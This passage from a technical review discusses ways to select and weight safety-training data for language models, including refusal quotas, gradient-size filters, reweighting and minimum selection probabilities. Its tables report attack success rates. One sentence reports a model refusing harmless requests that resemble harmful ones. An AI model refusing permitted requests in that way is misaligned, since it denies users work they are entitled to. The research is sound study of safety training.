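*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* tested quotas on safety data by finetuning Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples chosen from a collection of 2,483. One method drew equal numbers from each category of harm. A second did the same but used only refusals of harmful requests, after these proved more effective than other kinds of safety example in a preliminary test. A third chose the refusals closest to the center of each category, as measured by text embeddings.

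The table shows attack success rates.

| Safety examples added | Random | Equal categories | Equal categories, refusals only | Most typical refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 46.3% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

Using quotas and only refusals did better than random selection at every size, but by less than one point with 350 or more examples. With 150 examples, it also reduced the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, from 1.48 to 1.19. Without any safety data, the harm score was 2.37.

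Choosing the most typical refusals worked best with 100 examples but worst with 350. Typical examples may help at first but become redundant as more are added. Cosine selectors also favor typical examples, so they could have the same problem. But the experiment used only one such selection at each size, so the result at 350 may be a fluke.

The quotas covered the subject of the request but not the style of the response. A selection could therefore cover every category of harm with responses that all begin "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist you", as the study's sample refusal does.

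A developer could set quotas for combinations of subject and style, but the groups soon become small. With fourteen categories of harm and two styles, a budget of 150 examples leaves about five for each combination. The pruning experiments on Waterbirds showed that small groups can be a problem even when they are balanced.

### Leaving out examples with large gradients

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tried to preserve a model's safety during later training by avoiding examples with large gradients. They finetuned three models on four tasks in succession: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. From each batch, they removed examples with unusually high or low loss. Of the remaining examples, they kept those with gradient lengths closest to the median, until they had 20%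 of the original batch size.

The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four stages of training.

| Model | All data | Random 20% | Smallest gradients | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Training on less data accounts for some of the improvement, since random selection also helped, but avoiding examples with large gradients helped more. Using the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with using those with moderate gradients. Limiting the size of each update during ordinary training had much less effect, and Qwen2.5 still had an attack success rate of 31.2%. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered as well as the size of the updates.

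The filter also changed the mix of formats. When Bach and colleagues sorted 10,000 examples from Dolly by gradient size, the answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the large-gradient group, 55 in the moderate group and 202 in the small-gradient group. Classification tasks made up 28.6% of the large-gradient group, roughly 2.1 times their share of Dolly as a whole (about 13%). They argue that this raises no concern about fairness because the filter responds to format instead of subject matter. But a developer worried about selection effects would still need to audit the filter, because it removes mostly short answers.

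This filter's effect on safety data is hard to predict. One-line apologies have large gradients if the model assigns them low probability, but would have small ones if the model already refuses this way. The filter also does not use gradient direction, so it would have to supplement a selector based on gradient alignment. It would conflict most with the plain dot product, which tends to rank large gradients highly.

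### What weights cost

A developer can also keep the skewed selection and give rare kinds of examples more weight in the loss. Suppose a selection has 900 agreeing and 100 conflicting examples, and the developer wants the 60/40 mix found in the pool. Each example's weight is the desired share of its kind divided by the actual share, so agreeing examples get 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and conflicting ones get 0.4/0.1, or 4.

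Unequal weights make estimates less precise because a few examples then have most of the influence. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In this case, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.67² + 100 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500. It falls quickly as conflicting examples become rarer. The last column of the table gives the number of examples left if the developer restores the 60/40 mix by discarding agreeing examples.

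| Agreeing / conflicting | Weight of each conflicting example | Effective size | Examples left after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 4 | 500 | 250 |
| 950 / 50 | 8 | 279 | 125 |
| 990 / 10 | 40 | 61 | 25 |
| 1,000 / 0 | None works | – | – |

Reweighting cannot help if there are no conflicting examples to give more weight to. Even an effective size of 61 may be too optimistic for a language model, because the model still has only ten conflicting examples to learn from. A model that memorizes those ten will not necessarily handle new ones correctly.

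Unlike economists, who usually have to work with the data they have, a developer can select more examples from the pool. If the pool contains another 390 conflicting examples, replacing 390 of the agreeing ones with them gives a 600/400 mix without weights. Weights are therefore most useful for small corrections, or when the pool has no more examples of the kind needed.

### Random selection with a minimum probability

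Top-k selection may entirely exclude some kinds of example, and reweighting the selected data can't restore them. A developer can keep reweighting possible by giving every candidate a minimum probability of selection and recording each candidate's probability. Weighting each selected example by the inverse of its probability then makes the sample represent the pool, and a minimum of 1% keeps every weight at or below 100.

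Suppose a developer with 200,000 candidates and a budget of 10,000 sets each candidate's minimum selection probability at 1%. The selector takes the 8,081 highest-scoring candidates and about 1,919 of the others at random. If the pool contains 3,200 refusals that conflict with the target set's style and all of them rank below the top 10,000, the selector will take about 32 of them, whereas top-k would take none.

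Those 32 examples make weighting possible but inefficient. If the selection also contains all 4,800 refusals in the target set's style, weighting the refusals to restore the pool's 60/40 mix would give an effective size of only about 197. Raising the minimum to 10% for refusals alone would bring in about 320 conflicting refusals and increase the effective size to about 1,740, while using only 288 more places in the budget. It is therefore worth setting a higher minimum for kinds of example that matter in deployment.

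Giving each example a minimum probability of selection doesn't guarantee that every rare kind will appear. If each example has a 1% chance of being selected, a group of 300 will be missed entirely about 5% of the time. A quota can prevent this, but only for groups the developer has labelled. Random selection can also include examples with features nobody has noticed.

Adding randomness may reduce the benefit of selecting data. Dai and colleagues tested a variant of influence-based selection that adds randomness through temperature-based sampling. It averaged 43.6, 44.6 and 45.0 at the three budgets, close to LESS's 43.9, 44.4 and 45.2. But in that experiment LESS beat random selection only at the smallest budget, by half a point, so there was little benefit for randomness to reduce.

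### Why weights can stop working

In the two-feature classifier, giving each conflicting example in the 990/10 selection a weight of 40 makes the weighted loss the same as the loss on a 60/40 mix. The classifier then gets conflicting cases right after one training step instead of about 1,200. Reweighting works this well only because all conflicting examples in that model are alike, so ten are as informative as 400.

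In large networks, the effect of reweighting can fade as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to the share of images classified as dogs.

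The same thing happened when they finetuned BERT, an early language model, to detect whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, although developers usually finetune BERT for only three or four.

Weights matter most when a model can't fit every example and must trade errors on some for errors on others. A network large enough to fit them all has no such trade-off. In the two-feature classifier, the maximum-margin solution is the same whatever the weights. That solution ignores the alarming word, so it would do no harm there if the weights' effect faded. In Puli and colleagues' example with many noise features, the solution relied on the shortcut, and weights would not have changed that in the long run.

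Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If those inputs are linearly independent, training can reach only one set of parameters that fits every example exactly. Reweighting the examples changes the path to that solution but not the solution itself, even if the weights change during training.

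They extended the result to classification and to very wide neural networks. They also showed that regularization, a penalty that discourages large parameters, helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) also analyzed this fading, including for weights learned along with the model.

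Discarding data is often more reliable than reweighting because it changes which examples the model has to fit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing images from one class changed the predictions, and weighting the remaining images did not reverse the change. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that in large models, discarding majority examples gave low error on minority groups, but giving the minority more weight did not.

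*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* compared the two approaches on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.4% with reweighting, which sampled small groups more often, and 78.8% with subsampling, which cut every group to the size of the smallest. With only weak regularization and no early stopping, accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 points for subsampling. So reweighting can work nearly as well as discarding data, but only if the developer stops training at the right time or regularizes strongly enough.

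Choosing those settings also requires some labels. Choosing models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the results by 17.2 points with weighting and 10.4 points with discarding.

These experiments used image classifiers and BERT, so they don't settle what happens in current language models. Developers usually finetune current models for only a few passes, and example weights are more likely to have an effect in short training runs. For example, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* used three passes, and Bach and colleagues used one for each task in their main experiments. The weights' effect is most likely to fade when a developer trains for many passes on a small selection.

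In a 2026 experiment by Xue and colleagues, giving ordinary helpful answers most of the weight in training made a language model refuse fewer harmful requests that had been edited to be harmless, but most of the problem remained. The ordinary answers may not have taught the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording.

### When biased selection works better

Reweighting to remove bias can also make a model worse. In *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) compared selection with and without inverse-probability weights. They proved that in linear regression, the best weighted selection can have a larger error than unweighted selection by any factor, depending on the data.

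Corrective weights can increase error because they reduce the influence of the points most worth selecting. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, with the same noise everywhere. Points near the ends are the most informative about the slope. If a selector keeps the 10% of points farthest from zero, training on them without weights gives about half the squared error of the best weighted selection of the same size.

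A similar advantage appeared on real data, in a test with 34,345 street images and a classifier that predicted whether each contained a car. Unweighted selection often gave fewer errors than weighted selection, and training on a subset sometimes beat training on all the images.

This is a good argument against routinely weighting a selection to match the pool, but it depends on assumptions that gradient-selected safety data may not meet. It assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the pool, but a safety developer cares about deployment, where the distribution may differ. It also assumes that the selector chooses inputs without seeing their labels, but gradient alignment depends on the response, which is the label here.

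Finally, the best parameters for the selected data must be the same as those for the full dataset. Kolossov and colleagues note that without this condition, the error generally doesn't shrink toward zero as the dataset grows. Choosing the highest 5% of outcomes, as in the earlier example, breaks the condition because it shifts the estimated mean by 2.06 standard deviations regardless of pool size.

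The theorem supports over-sampling certain requests more than it supports over-sampling certain responses. A developer might include more borderline requests, where the decision to refuse is hardest, as long as the responses are typical of good responses to those requests. If a selector instead keeps only the apologetic refusals of each request, the theorem gives no reason to expect the bias to help.

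In this theory, the best unweighted rule is usually a hard cutoff, which keeps every example above a certain score and none below it. A developer who uses a hard cutoff can't correct the selection later with weights, as they could with random selection.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The table shows how close each test came to gradient-selected safety data.

| Remedy | Selected by gradient alignment? | Measured safety? |
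|---|---|---|
| Two-sided score | Yes | Yes |
| BIDS | Yes | No |
| Quotas for harm categories and refusals | No | Yes |
| AAS | No | Yes |
| Avoiding large gradients | No, used gradient size | Yes |
| Loss weights and discarding data | No | No, except for Xue and colleagues' weights |

Only the two-sided score meets both conditions. It corrected He and colleagues' ranking of harmless examples, but when Reddy and colleagues used it to filter Tulu 3, attack success rates changed by less than 3 percentage points. Neither experiment measured whether the score reduced the share of an incidental feature in the selected data.

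Matched target sets, format projection, quotas for response style and a minimum selection probability are still only proposals for gradient-selected safety data. Matched target sets would be the easiest to test, because the developer could reuse the pool's stored gradients and compute new gradients only for the target examples.
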